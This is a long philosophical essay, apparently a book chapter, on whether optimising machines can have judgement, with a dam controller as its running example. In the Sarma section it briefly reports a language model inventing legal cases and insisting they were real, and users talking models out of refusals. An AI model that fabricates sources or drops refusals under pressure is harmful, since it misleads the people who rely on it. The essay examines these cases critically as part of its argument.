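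The case for a general-purpose learner is stronger if the problems people care about share a lot of structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that they do, and that neural networks are well suited to that structure. If so, one set of built-in expectations could serve for rivers, railways and chess. The theorem implies that an optimiser needs expectations that fit its problems, but not that a person must supply new ones for every task.

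### A prior that an agent never outgrows

A preference for simplicity still depends on the universal Turing machine (an idealised computer) used to measure program length. The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction, because changing it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can matter greatly for an agent that acts.

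They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter invented. AIXI assigns some probability to every environment in a very broad class that includes all the computable ones, with more for those that have short programs, and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure as long as the agent and the measure use the same machine. But one can choose the machine so that AIXI sticks to almost any policy, even a foolish one. The construction goes like this:

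1. Pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as "keep the gates shut whatever happens".
2. Take an ordinary mixture of all the environments, weighted by simplicity, and call it ξ.
3. Invent an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
4. Form a new mixture, ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

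The new mixture still gives every environment some weight, so it remains universal. If ε is 0.01, ν has a hundred times the weight of ξ. As long as the agent obeys the policy, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change that ratio. Suppose the best possible total reward is 1. If the agent disobeys, it earns nothing more if ν is the true environment and at most 1 if ξ is, so the expected value of disobeying is at most 1/101. The agent will therefore keep the gates shut as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it will never find out that opening them was safe.

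Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Whatever machine the measure uses, there is another that would bring AIXI's score as close as you like to the minimum. And for any policy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost the maximum. In a task that rewards correct predictions of ones and zeros, a dogmatic prior could keep AIXI on a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

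The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. One could require that any acceptable machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The damage is avoidable in some settings. An agent that can always recover from its mistakes and looks far enough ahead eventually learns to act almost as well as possible. Forcing the agent to explore also helps, but it may then have to try things it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. At a dam, that could mean opening every gate during a flood. So Legg and Hutter's formula needs a choice that it doesn't supply, and a bad choice can be disastrous, but it doesn't follow that a sensible one would be.

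### Savage's small worlds

AIXI considers every computable environment. A person or a working program must use a much smaller model, and the statistician Leonard Savage thought that decision theory applied only within such a model. In Savage's theory, published in 1954, someone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency acts as though they had assigned a probability to each state of the world and a utility to each outcome, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility.

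Many economists now treat Savage's decision theory as the rational way to make any decision. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage himself called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside what he named a small world. A world is small if the person can look before they leap, which means working out in advance what they would believe and do after learning anything they might learn.

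On Binmore's reading, the restriction exists because the axioms require only consistency and do nothing to make the probabilities accurate. Savage expected people to start with gut feelings and revise the ones that conflicted until the whole set was consistent. When the economist Maurice Allais showed that Savage's own answers to a puzzle about gambles were inconsistent, Savage changed them. Binmore calls this process "massaging" and stresses that the theory contains no model of it, although someone has to finish it before the calculations begin.

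Suppose the dam's operators allow for three kinds of weather and two levels of power price. They can think through all six combinations. Then a landslide upstream blocks the river. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, shifts probability among the possibilities in the model, but it can't add a landslide that the model left out. Binmore thinks the operators would be foolish not to think again at that point, and that their new probabilities need not follow from the old ones by any rule.

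Savage could not give criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. Because he founded the theory, his view is useful support for people who think that optimisation depends on judgement. But somebody else may yet formalise what he could not.

### Which goals fit into a reward

The ranking has to have a particular shape as well. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives step by step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only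 on the latest observation and action can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
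5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step.

If all five hold, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues as h is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the first step and γ(t) is the discount on everything after it. There is a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The discount follows from the preferences, so how much the future counts is part of the goal and engineers can't treat it as a technical setting. Adding up rewards with no discount at all requires a stronger axiom, which comes from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022).

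Some ordinary goals violate these axioms. A person might be unable to rank justice and mercy, yet not be indifferent between them, which violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that expressing a goal as a reward requires assuming that all outcomes are comparable and all values commensurable. A reward function that includes both revenue and the village's safety puts a price on that safety, even if the dam's owners refuse to set one.

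Goals with limits can also violate independence. Suppose the goal is to maximise expected revenue while keeping the chance of a flood at or below 1 per cent. Plan A earns £10,000 with a 1 per cent chance of a flood, and plan B earns £20,000 with a 1.5 per cent chance. A is better, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose we toss a coin to choose between each plan and a third one that earns nothing and carries no risk. The gamble with A has an expected revenue of £5,000 and a flood risk of 0.5 per cent, and the gamble with B has £10,000 and 0.75 per cent. Both are within the limit, so B's gamble is better. The order has reversed, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

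Other failures are easier to repair. If the farms should get water every other day, whether it is good to open the gate today depends on whether it was opened yesterday. This conflicts with the fifth axiom, but adding "the gate opened yesterday" to the description of the present resolves the conflict. Whoever decides what the description contains therefore also decides which goals the reward can express.

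Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis holds for preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and they provide an efficient method for constructing the reward from those preferences. A machine could therefore turn such preferences into a reward, but it would still need to get the preferences from somewhere.

### The regress of objectives

Perhaps another optimiser could supply them. The regress argument is meant to show that this can't go on for ever:

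1. Every optimiser has an objective.
2. If it chose that objective by optimising, it ranked the candidates by some further objective.
3. No objective can be the one by which it was itself chosen.
4. No chain of such choices is infinitely long.
5. So every chain starts with an objective that nobody and nothing chose by optimising.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of optimisation, but it is weaker than it looks, because an objective may be nothing more than an ordering that an observer finds useful. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) observes that one can attribute a goal to anything that produces outputs. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing where its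 boundary lies, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. The regress argument still holds, because it needs only an ordering, whether or not anybody has written it down.

Premise 2 holds for the same reason. An optimiser might draw its objective at random, but then it wouldn't have chosen that objective by optimising. If it learns its objective from people, it still needs a standard for what counts as learning it correctly.

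Premise 3 is the most doubtful. A controller that maximises revenue would probably choose revenue again if it could choose its own objective, since any other aim would earn less. Revenue is the best objective when judged by revenue, so the chain closes into a loop. Reasoning about reasoning might settle in a similar way, and *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) mentions work by Lipman on whether such sequences converge to a fixed point. But a controller designed to serve only the village would keep its objective for the same reason. The loop explains why a controller keeps the objective it has, but not why it had that objective in the first place.

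Something similar happens with decision rules. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses why programmers can't leave a system to improve its own decision procedure. It considers an agent that follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action that will cause the best results. The theory does badly when somebody has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. If the agent can rewrite itself, it will switch to a procedure that handles such cases well, but only those that begin after the switch. This is because it chooses the new procedure using causal decision theory, according to which it has nothing to gain from changing how it handles cases where the prediction has already been made.

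Premise 4 holds for real machines, but a common argument for it skips a step. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a related regress and traces it to the economists Herbert Simon and Reinhard Selten. An agent with limited time has to decide how much of it to spend on a problem, then how much to spend on deciding that, and so on, until the total is infinite. In Selten's words, "The activity of optimizing cannot optimize its own procedure." But infinitely many levels would take only two hours if the first took an hour and each later one took half as long as the one before. This can't happen on a real computer, because every step takes some minimum time. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) avoids the regress by accepting that the highest level of reasoning won't be optimal, which more or less grants the conclusion.

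So the argument works if we restate premise 3 to say that self-approval doesn't count as a choice. People can't hand over every choice to optimisers, and in that sense the delegation claim is true. But the claim is weak, because the owners of the dam could write a single sentence, "pursue whatever the people of the valley would agree to", and leave everything else to machines.

### Can learning supply the starting point?

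An optimiser can revise the expectations it started with. A program can learn from ten years of river data that storms are more common than its designers thought, and a neural network can develop its own ways of describing the data. This is a good argument against the view that a person must get the model right in advance.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) shows the limit of the reply. In its example, two professors, Smith and Jones, design search algorithms, and Smith's have usually done better. If we count every logically possible world that fits this record, Jones starts winning in as many of them as Smith goes on winning. Expecting Smith's next algorithm to do better seems reasonable, but like all learning from a track record, it relies on an assumption about how the future resembles the past. More records can't justify that assumption without relying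 on it again.

Wolpert adds that scientists argue about most assumptions of this kind, such as a preference for smooth curves, but nobody disputes testing theories on new data. Learning can therefore replace disputed assumptions with ones that almost everyone accepts. That should satisfy an engineer, even though learning still has to start from some assumption.

Learning helps less with the ranking. The controller might learn from ten years of data that water reaches the village within five hours of a large release. But the data will not make the village matter for its own sake unless the controller's objective already gives some weight to the village, or to the opinions of people who care about it.

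Human beings are in much the same position. Evolution and upbringing gave them their first desires, which they didn't choose by comparing alternatives, and their sense of what is worth noticing and what is likely to happen next. If an unchosen starting point made a controller unintelligent, it would make its operators unintelligent too, so the regress can't support the conceptual claim by itself. A critic would have to add that people can later question what they started with in some way that no optimiser can.

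An optimiser's starting point doesn't have to come from a judgement. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, though nobody decided that it should. An engineer may have typed "revenue" as the objective because the previous contract used it. The controller's ten-hour horizon may be a default from software written for a smaller dam. The program will still run with that horizon, but it won't account for a flood that takes eleven hours to reach the village.

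## Judgement and why it is said to exceed rules

An experienced operator might notice that the controller's horizon was too short for this dam even if the manual didn't say to check it. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to explain this kind of ability, and several have argued that no set of rules can replace it. Some writers on AI go further and conclude that no machine, or at least no optimiser, could have it. The arguments about rules are good, but they are not enough to establish the conclusion about machines.

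### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to do what it takes to hit a target we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the target is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the target is bad. He says practical wisdom requires cleverness, but also the right target and the ability to see what the particular case calls for.

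Cleverness, in Aristotle's sense, is very nearly optimisation power. Both are the ability to hit a given target, though Yudkowsky also measures how small the target is. Aristotle considers a successful optimiser with a bad objective, a clever bad man who calculates his way to what he wanted. In that sense the man has deliberated correctly, but he has got himself a great evil.

Deliberate mistakes show the difference between cleverness and wisdom. Aristotle observes that in an art, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident. A chess master who throws a game to encourage a child is still a master. In practical wisdom, a deliberate error is worse, so a dam operator who knowingly floods a village is further from having it than one who misreads a gauge. Optimisation power is like an art in this respect, because a controller that could earn the maximum loses none of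 its power when its owners tell it to earn less.

The ability to judge particular cases comes from experience. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, is less able to improve anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle thinks this is why young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise. The last step in deciding what to do is a kind of perception, like seeing that a figure is a triangle, and argument can't replace it. He concludes that we should listen to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say.

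A clever villain also needs to see what a case calls for. A poisoner, for example, must know which mushrooms are deadly, not just that some are. So this ability can be judgement about how to pursue a given goal, and only choosing the right goal requires judgement about goals. Aristotle doubts that the two kinds of judgement can be separated so neatly, because he thinks that wickedness deceives people about the starting points of action and that nobody can be practically wise without being good. On this view, the orthogonality thesis is true of cleverness and false of practical wisdom. But Aristotle counts cleverness as a real ability, so his view only partly supports the conceptual claim. He also does not reserve practical wisdom for humans. The *Ethics* notes that people credit some animals with it because those animals show foresight about their own lives.

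Telling someone to act wisely does not give them practical wisdom. A patient who asks which medicines to take learns nothing from the answer "those that a good doctor would prescribe", although the answer is true. The objective "pursue whatever the people of the valley would agree to" has the same weakness, because a machine given it still has to work out what they would agree to, and doing so requires most of the judgement.

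### Rules for applying rules

Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason*, gives a reason to think that a longer manual wouldn't help. The reasoning goes like this:

1. To apply a rule, someone has to settle whether the case in front of them falls under it.
2. If a second rule settled that, someone would have to apply the second rule.
3. Applying the second rule would take a third, and so on without end.
4. But people do apply rules.
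5. So at some point they apply a rule without another rule to tell them how.

Suppose the manual says to lower the reservoir before a severe storm. The operator has to decide whether tonight's storm is severe. The company could define "severe" as more than 50 millimetres of rain in a day, but the operator would still have to decide whether a forecast of 40 to 60 millimetres counts.

Kant calls this ability judgement and describes it as a talent that people can exercise but nobody can teach. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules, and even teach them well, yet stumble when applying them, either because they lack the talent or because they haven't had enough training through examples and practice. Kant regards this training as the one great benefit of examples. He says in a footnote that a lack of judgement is properly called "stupidity" and has no cure. In *Kant’s Answer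 to the Question “What is Stupidity?”*, Pakalski (2023) takes this to be a lasting problem for the Enlightenment, which relied on people's mental maturity.

Kant makes an exception for a few very general concepts, such as cause, because philosophy can specify in advance how they apply to experience. That doesn't help the operator, who deals with ordinary cases. Allison (2001) explains in *Kant's Theory of Taste* that in such cases a person must, at some level, simply be able to see whether the case fits the rule. Allison also describes Kant's later distinction between determinative judgement, in which we start with a rule and decide whether a case falls under it, and reflective judgement, in which we start with a case and look for a rule or concept that fits it. Deciding whether a storm is severe takes determinative judgement. When a landslide that nobody planned for blocks the river, the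 operators need reflective judgement, which the regress of rules does little to explain.

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, found a similar regress in intelligent action of every kind. He argued against the view that an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers a proposition about how to do it. People can consider propositions intelligently or stupidly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, no intelligent act could ever begin.

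Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim of the game. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly. The right maxim may not come to mind when it is needed, and even if it does, the opponent may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. Maxims about how to apply maxims would present the same difficulty. Ryle concludes that intelligence is a way of doing things and requires no separate mental act.

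Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that the regress never begins. It requires that people first consider a piece of knowledge, as a separate act, whenever they use it. But someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, usually without considering any proposition. Stanley and Williamson therefore see no obstacle to treating knowledge of how to do something as knowledge of a fact, namely that a certain way of doing it works. On their view, the knower must also grasp that way practically, which someone who has only read about it may not do. Small, in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, notes that the contemporary debate is typically between "intellectualists", who hold a view of this kind, and their critics.

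Julia Tanney defends Ryle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. Even if knowledge can guide action without deliberation, something must still apply the right piece of knowledge at the right moment. If that takes intelligence, the original problem returns. If it happens mechanically, Tanney asks what the stored propositions were supposed to explain. The question seems fair for the chess player, who has the propositions but lacks the skill. Stanley and Williamson can answer that the player doesn't grasp them in the practical way, but most of the explanation then depends on the word "practical".

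Neither Ryle's view nor Stanley and Williamson's gives us a reason to deny judgement to machines. If intelligence lies in how an agent performs, as Ryle argues, a machine might perform in that way. Stanley and Williamson's view allows stored knowledge to produce skilled action without any prior act of thought, and a computer might do that too.

### Why a good person's conduct doesn't fit a code

The philosopher John McDowell's essay *Virtue and Reason* (1979) argues that rules cannot settle every moral case, even if we accept the regress and leave a little judgement for applying them. A kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires. If they try to write down what they know as a code, however carefully, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong. They haven't changed their mind about kindness, so the code never captured what they knew.

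"Never make a large release at night without first warning the village" seems an excellent rule for the dam, but the operators may have to break it if a crack opens in the dam wall at two in the morning and the telephones are down. The company can add an exception for emergencies, but somebody will still have to decide what counts as an emergency.

McDowell rejects the objection that people who act consistently must be following some rule, even if they can't state it. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2, gets as far as 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil sincerely believes this continues the series in the same way. Repeating the formula won't help, because the pupil can misapply that too. The rest of us agree on how to continue because we share a training and react to it in the same way. If even arithmetic depends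 on this, the lack of a formula for kindness is no evidence that kind people are inconsistent.

The answer removes an objection, but it doesn't prove that every code will fail. The evidence for that claim is mostly that every code so far has needed exceptions. It may also sometimes be better to trust the rule over the reaction. Pilots use checklists partly because an experienced person can feel certain and be wrong. McDowell's argument is strongest where nearly everyone who understands the case agrees that the rule gives the wrong answer.

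### From "no rule captures it" to "no machine has it"

The quickest route from these arguments to a conclusion about AI has two premises:

1. No set of rules settles every case well.
2. A computer can only follow rules.
3. So no computer settles every case well.

The regresses of Kant and Ryle depend on the idea that following a rule involves understanding it and deciding whether it applies. A processor does neither. When the water passes a certain level, a voltage changes and the gate opens, and the circuit needs no further rule about what counts as passing the level. If it did, the regress would imply that thermostats can't work. In a machine, as in a person, the chain of rules ends in something that simply responds, and whether it responds well is a separate question.

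Trained networks don't apply stated rules. Nobody can write down how to recognise a friend's face, but engineers can show a network many faces and let training adjust its numerical weights until it gets most of them right. This is close to Kant's advice that examples and practice sharpen judgement, though he thought practice was no use to someone without the talent. The no free lunch theorems support a similar point, that networks learn well only if their built-in expectations suit the problem.

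The finished weights are themselves a rule, since together with some arithmetic they fix the network's response to every input, but this makes the argument weaker. If "rules" includes a list of billions of weights, premise 1 is unsupported, because McDowell's examples concern codes that people can state and understand. If "rules" means only codes of that kind, premise 2 is false. A machine may still be able to compute, and perhaps learn, a skill that nobody can put into words. Human judgement may be such a skill, if a computer could in principle reproduce the physical processes in a brain.

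A machine could learn judgement, but any given machine may not have done so. A network that copies ten years of an expert's decisions might match the expert in every ordinary year and fail on the night of the landslide. If McDowell is right, the company can't rule this out by checking the network against a complete list of correct answers, since nobody can write one. Whoever writes the objective faces the same difficulty, because an objective stated in a few lines is itself a short code, and a powerful optimiser will apply it even where its authors would have made an exception. McDowell's argument therefore supports caution about written objectives more than scepticism about machines.

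### Reckoning, commitment and stakes

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, accepted that learning had overcome much of the trouble with rules but still denied that machines had judgement. He made this argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and, more briefly, in Scientific American's *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. Smith calls what computers do reckoning, which means manipulating the representations they receive as input. Early AI reckoned by drawing long chains of inference from a few statements. Current AI uses enormous numbers of weak correlations, and Smith thinks it does better because the world doesn't come already divided into objects and properties. For example, a network can keep the density and shape of a tumour as well as the label "lung cancer".

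Judgement requires commitment to the world itself. A system with judgement can distinguish how things appear from how they are, and it defers to how they are. Smith gives the example of a coffee cup that seems to leap two inches into the air. Smith wouldn't believe it, and would suspect an unnoticed blink, a knock to the desk or an earthquake. Because impossible things don't happen, seeing one is evidence of a mistake, which may lie in the observer's concepts. The system must also have something at stake. It has to be vulnerable to real threats and to care, or, in a phrase Smith borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland, "give a damn".

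In a tribute after Smith's death, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell (2026) agrees that nobody has yet begun to work out how to build judgement. Mitchell adds that language models receive the world "on a silver platter", as text written by people who have already divided it into intelligible things. Mitchell also quotes Smith's fears that people would rely on reckoning in situations that need judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect human thought to resemble it.

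Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had voiced similar fears in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, whether or not computers could perform them. This is a version of the delegation claim, and it does not depend on Smith being right about what machines lack.

A machine could show at least some of the commitment that Smith describes. If a gauge shows that the reservoir has risen two metres in a minute without any rain, a controller can reject the reading, compare it with a gauge upstream and flag the gauge for inspection. Smith could object that engineers foresaw faulty gauges and that the controller is only checking one representation against another. But Smith's doubts about the coffee cup also rest on other beliefs and perceptions. People can suspect a far wider range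 of mistakes than this controller, including mistakes in their own concepts, but that looks like a difference of degree that experiments could measure.

It is less clear why judgement should need stakes. Stakes help explain why an agent checks anything, since one that cared about nothing might as well accept whatever appears. But we usually want a judge in court to have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict, and Smith's own definition in the 2019 book calls judgement "dispassionate". Smith could say that a good judge still cares about getting the verdict right. That is plausible, but it would mean that judgement requires caring rather than vulnerability, since the judge is in no danger.

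Caring may be unnecessary too, if all it contributes is thorough checking. Training that penalises mistakes might produce a system that checks just as thoroughly without caring about anything. If judgement only means deciding such cases well, that system could have it, though Smith would call what it does superb reckoning. The dispute is partly about what "judgement" means and partly empirical. If systems with nothing at stake keep making a kind of mistake that people who care avoid, an account of judgement should include Smith's requirement.

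### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, sets caring and consciousness aside and argues that optimisation itself is the obstacle. A norm, in Sarma's sense, is a standard such as "do not assert what your evidence doesn't support", which covers cases that nobody foresaw. The argument, published in February 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that responds to norms treats some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing them.
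2. It can also stop when it is about to cross one. Detecting the boundary triggers the stop directly, without any comparison of how well stopping and continuing would score.
3. Developers train language models with human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions combine accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score.
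4. On a single score, every value has a price. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
5. A system that always takes the highest-scoring option never really stops. It treats a forbidden option as a low-scoring one and moves on to the next best.
6. So a system of this kind can't respond to norms, however large it becomes.

Sarma supports the second premise with another regress. A monitor that reasons about whether the system's reasoning has gone wrong depends on the capacity it is checking, so it would need a monitor of its own. Something must therefore interrupt the process without reasoning, as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. Sarma's engineering example is a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its software hangs. The example shows that the regress doesn't count against machines in general, and Sarma leaves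 open whether engineers could build a norm-responsive machine with a different design.

The fourth premise is right about rewards, since a single reward can't express a fixed limit on flood risk. But an optimiser needs only an ordering of outcomes. The dam's controller could first discard every schedule that would flood the village and then rank the rest by revenue. A discarded schedule would stay excluded however much revenue it offered, and if no schedules remained, the controller could stop and call an operator.

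Sarma classes such constraints as "external management", because a filter blocks the cases on its list without grasping the principle behind them. This is a reasonable complaint about lists, but in making it Sarma drops the claim that optimisers must treat everything as open to trade-off, and returns to the older question of whether a machine can recognise a case that is not on any list. Sarma argues that it cannot, because norms have to cover endless variation and no finite set of rules can do that. Endless variation alone does not show this, since a short program can add any two whole numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. Sarma would need a separate argument that no program could handle the kind of variation that norms have to cover.

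Humans also optimise, for money and status among other things, but Sarma argues that this doesn't prevent them from responding to norms. On Sarma's account, the objective determines every step in an optimisation-based AI but not every step of human thinking, even though people's behaviour often optimises something. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet the brains it produced work by their own logic and don't calculate reproductive success as they go. An executive chasing higher earnings can still stop at a moral boundary, though executives often fail to.

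This reply may defend language models as well as people. Reward shapes a model's weights during training. Once the model is deployed, it uses those weights to produce probabilities for the next piece of text, normally without calculating any reward. The reward is then related to the model much as reproductive success is related to a person. Training might have produced a mechanism that detects a boundary and stops, but we can't infer whether it did from the fact that training was optimisation.

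Sarma points to failures as evidence that there is no such mechanism. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case, lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and had assured them were real. Users can also talk models out of refusing harmful requests, which Sarma takes to show that the refusals were only strong preferences. But people also invent evidence and give way under pressure. Sarma says that people who do so have failed to use a capacity they have, but that a model that does so never had it. Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that the capacity is absent but never that it is present. By that standard, no record of good behaviour could count in a model's favour, while a person who gave way as often as the model would still be presumed to have the capacity.

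## How an agent knows what is relevant

Before deciding that tonight is an exception to the rules, an operator has to notice what makes it one. A crack in the dam wall is obviously important once somebody points it out, but it is harder to explain how anyone picks it out from the thousands of other facts available, such as the temperature in the gatehouse or the age of the paint. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem, although the name originally referred to a narrower puzzle in logic.

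### The puzzle in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, described the original problem in 1969. They wanted programs to work out the effects of an action by deducing them from written statements. Suppose the reservoir controller has two such statements:

- After the controller opens the gate, the gate is open.
- After the controller switches on the floodlights, the floodlights are on.

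The controller opens the gate and then switches on the floodlights. Anyone would assume that the gate is still open, but this doesn't follow from the two statements, because neither rules out that switching on the lights shuts the gate. The designers could add a "frame axiom" saying that switching on the lights doesn't shut the gate, and another saying that opening the gate doesn't affect the lights. But most actions leave most facts unchanged, so a program with 50 actions and 200 facts would need almost 10,000 frame axioms.

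A single rule would be simpler, which is to assume that nothing has changed unless there is evidence that it has. Classical logic can't express this rule, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. The controller needs to conclude that the gate is open, then withdraw that conclusion if new information shows that the lights and the gate share a fuse. Researchers therefore developed logics that let a program withdraw conclusions.

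Early programs that assumed as little change as possible went wrong even in simple cases. In an example that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a victim. The assumption doesn't determine whether the victim dies or the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait, because both outcomes involve the same number of changes. Logicians have since found better methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

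Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, argues that the objections philosophers later raised under the same name are only superficially related to the original puzzle. That seems right about the logic, since a controller could have a perfect way of recording what an action leaves unchanged and still fail to take the crack into account.

### Dennett's three robots

Daniel Dennett introduced the wider problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story. A robot called R1 needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it goes off. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but didn't work out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. An agent can have the right fact in memory and still fail to use it when it matters.

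The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. R1D1 makes no mistakes in its reasoning, but it fails because nearly all the true consequences of an action are useless and it has no way to deduce the useful ones first.

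The designers then teach R2D1 to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications. It is still adding irrelevant ones to its list of things to ignore when the bomb goes off again. All of R2D1's labels may be correct, but it has to derive an implication before it can label it, so it does R1D1's work plus the labelling. To save any time, it would have to leave most implications unexamined. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who saw the same fault in adding rules about relevance to a logical system. The system would still produce all the unwanted theorems, plus "annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

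Better forecasts would not save these robots. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of its action. It knows how likely the wheels are to make a noise, that there is almost certainly no live elephant in the room, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with a probability of 0.997. It still has to find that last fact among all the others in time. This is a problem for the idea that intelligence is only prediction, unless predicting includes choosing what to predict. Dennett also says that a creature that could solve any problem but needed a million years to do it would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition sets no limit on thinking time, so it could count such a creature as intelligent.

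Researchers were already trying one remedy, which was to give programs stereotypes of common situations. A controller with a stereotype of a storm would automatically check the rainfall and the spillway and assume everything else was normal. Dennett thought such programs behaved well while the world matched their stereotypes but could not recover when it didn't, much like insects that keep repeating a routine after it stops making sense. People rely on stereotypes too, but they can usually fall back on a deeper understanding.

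Dennett did not see the problem as a reason to give up on AI. People also have to find the few facts that matter now in an enormous store of knowledge, and generations of philosophers had failed to notice that this needed explaining.

### Fodor: anything might be relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a more pessimistic conclusion. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that acts has to decide which of its beliefs to reconsider.
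2. Any belief can turn out to bear on any other, given suitable background beliefs.
3. So no limit on what to consider is safe if the agent fixes it in advance.
4. Considering every belief would take far too long.
5. People nevertheless manage to reconsider roughly the right beliefs.
6. So they don't do it by computation, at least of the kind in classical AI, where rules operate on stored sentences.

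The second premise is more plausible than it may sound. Football results can be relevant to a dam. If the national team reaches a final, millions of people may put the kettle on at half-time, and the price of electricity may jump for a few minutes. Fodor compared this to science, where a finding in one field can support or undermine a theory in another. Analogies are an extreme case, because they connect subjects that nobody had thought were related.

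McDermott defended AI with what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a program updates the facts that an action directly changes and leaves the rest alone. Most symbolic programs have used some version of this strategy. It takes little computation, but a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard may then fail to account for the spoon inside the cup, much as R1 failed to account for the bomb. Fodor called the difficulty of knowing when one has checked enough "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

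Search engines cast doubt on the fourth premise. They can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, without reading billions of pages one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the real mystery is how a reasoner would know to look up bananas and mandolins. That is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The size of the agent's memory is no longer the obstacle, and Fodor has to show that no computation could supply the right query.

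The fifth premise is qualified with "roughly" because people miss a great deal. In Dennett's example, someone carefully plans how to move a piano and then meets an obstacle they could have foreseen. An agent with limited time might do well enough with a boundary between relevant and irrelevant that is usually in the right place. Fodor rightly answered that this doesn't explain how the agent draws the boundary. But experience might draw it by strengthening connections that have proved useful, and then nobody would need to state it as a rule. Fodor's argument against stored sentences doesn't rule this out, though some philosophers think a version of the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

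The assumption that an action leaves most things unchanged depends on how one describes them. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle in the universe at a moment when his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge therefore changes a fact about every particle. Nobody would describe the world like that, but it is hard to state a principle that rules it out. A controller needs a sensible description of outcomes before it can reasonably assume that opening a gate leaves most of them unchanged.

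### Dreyfus: relevance and skill

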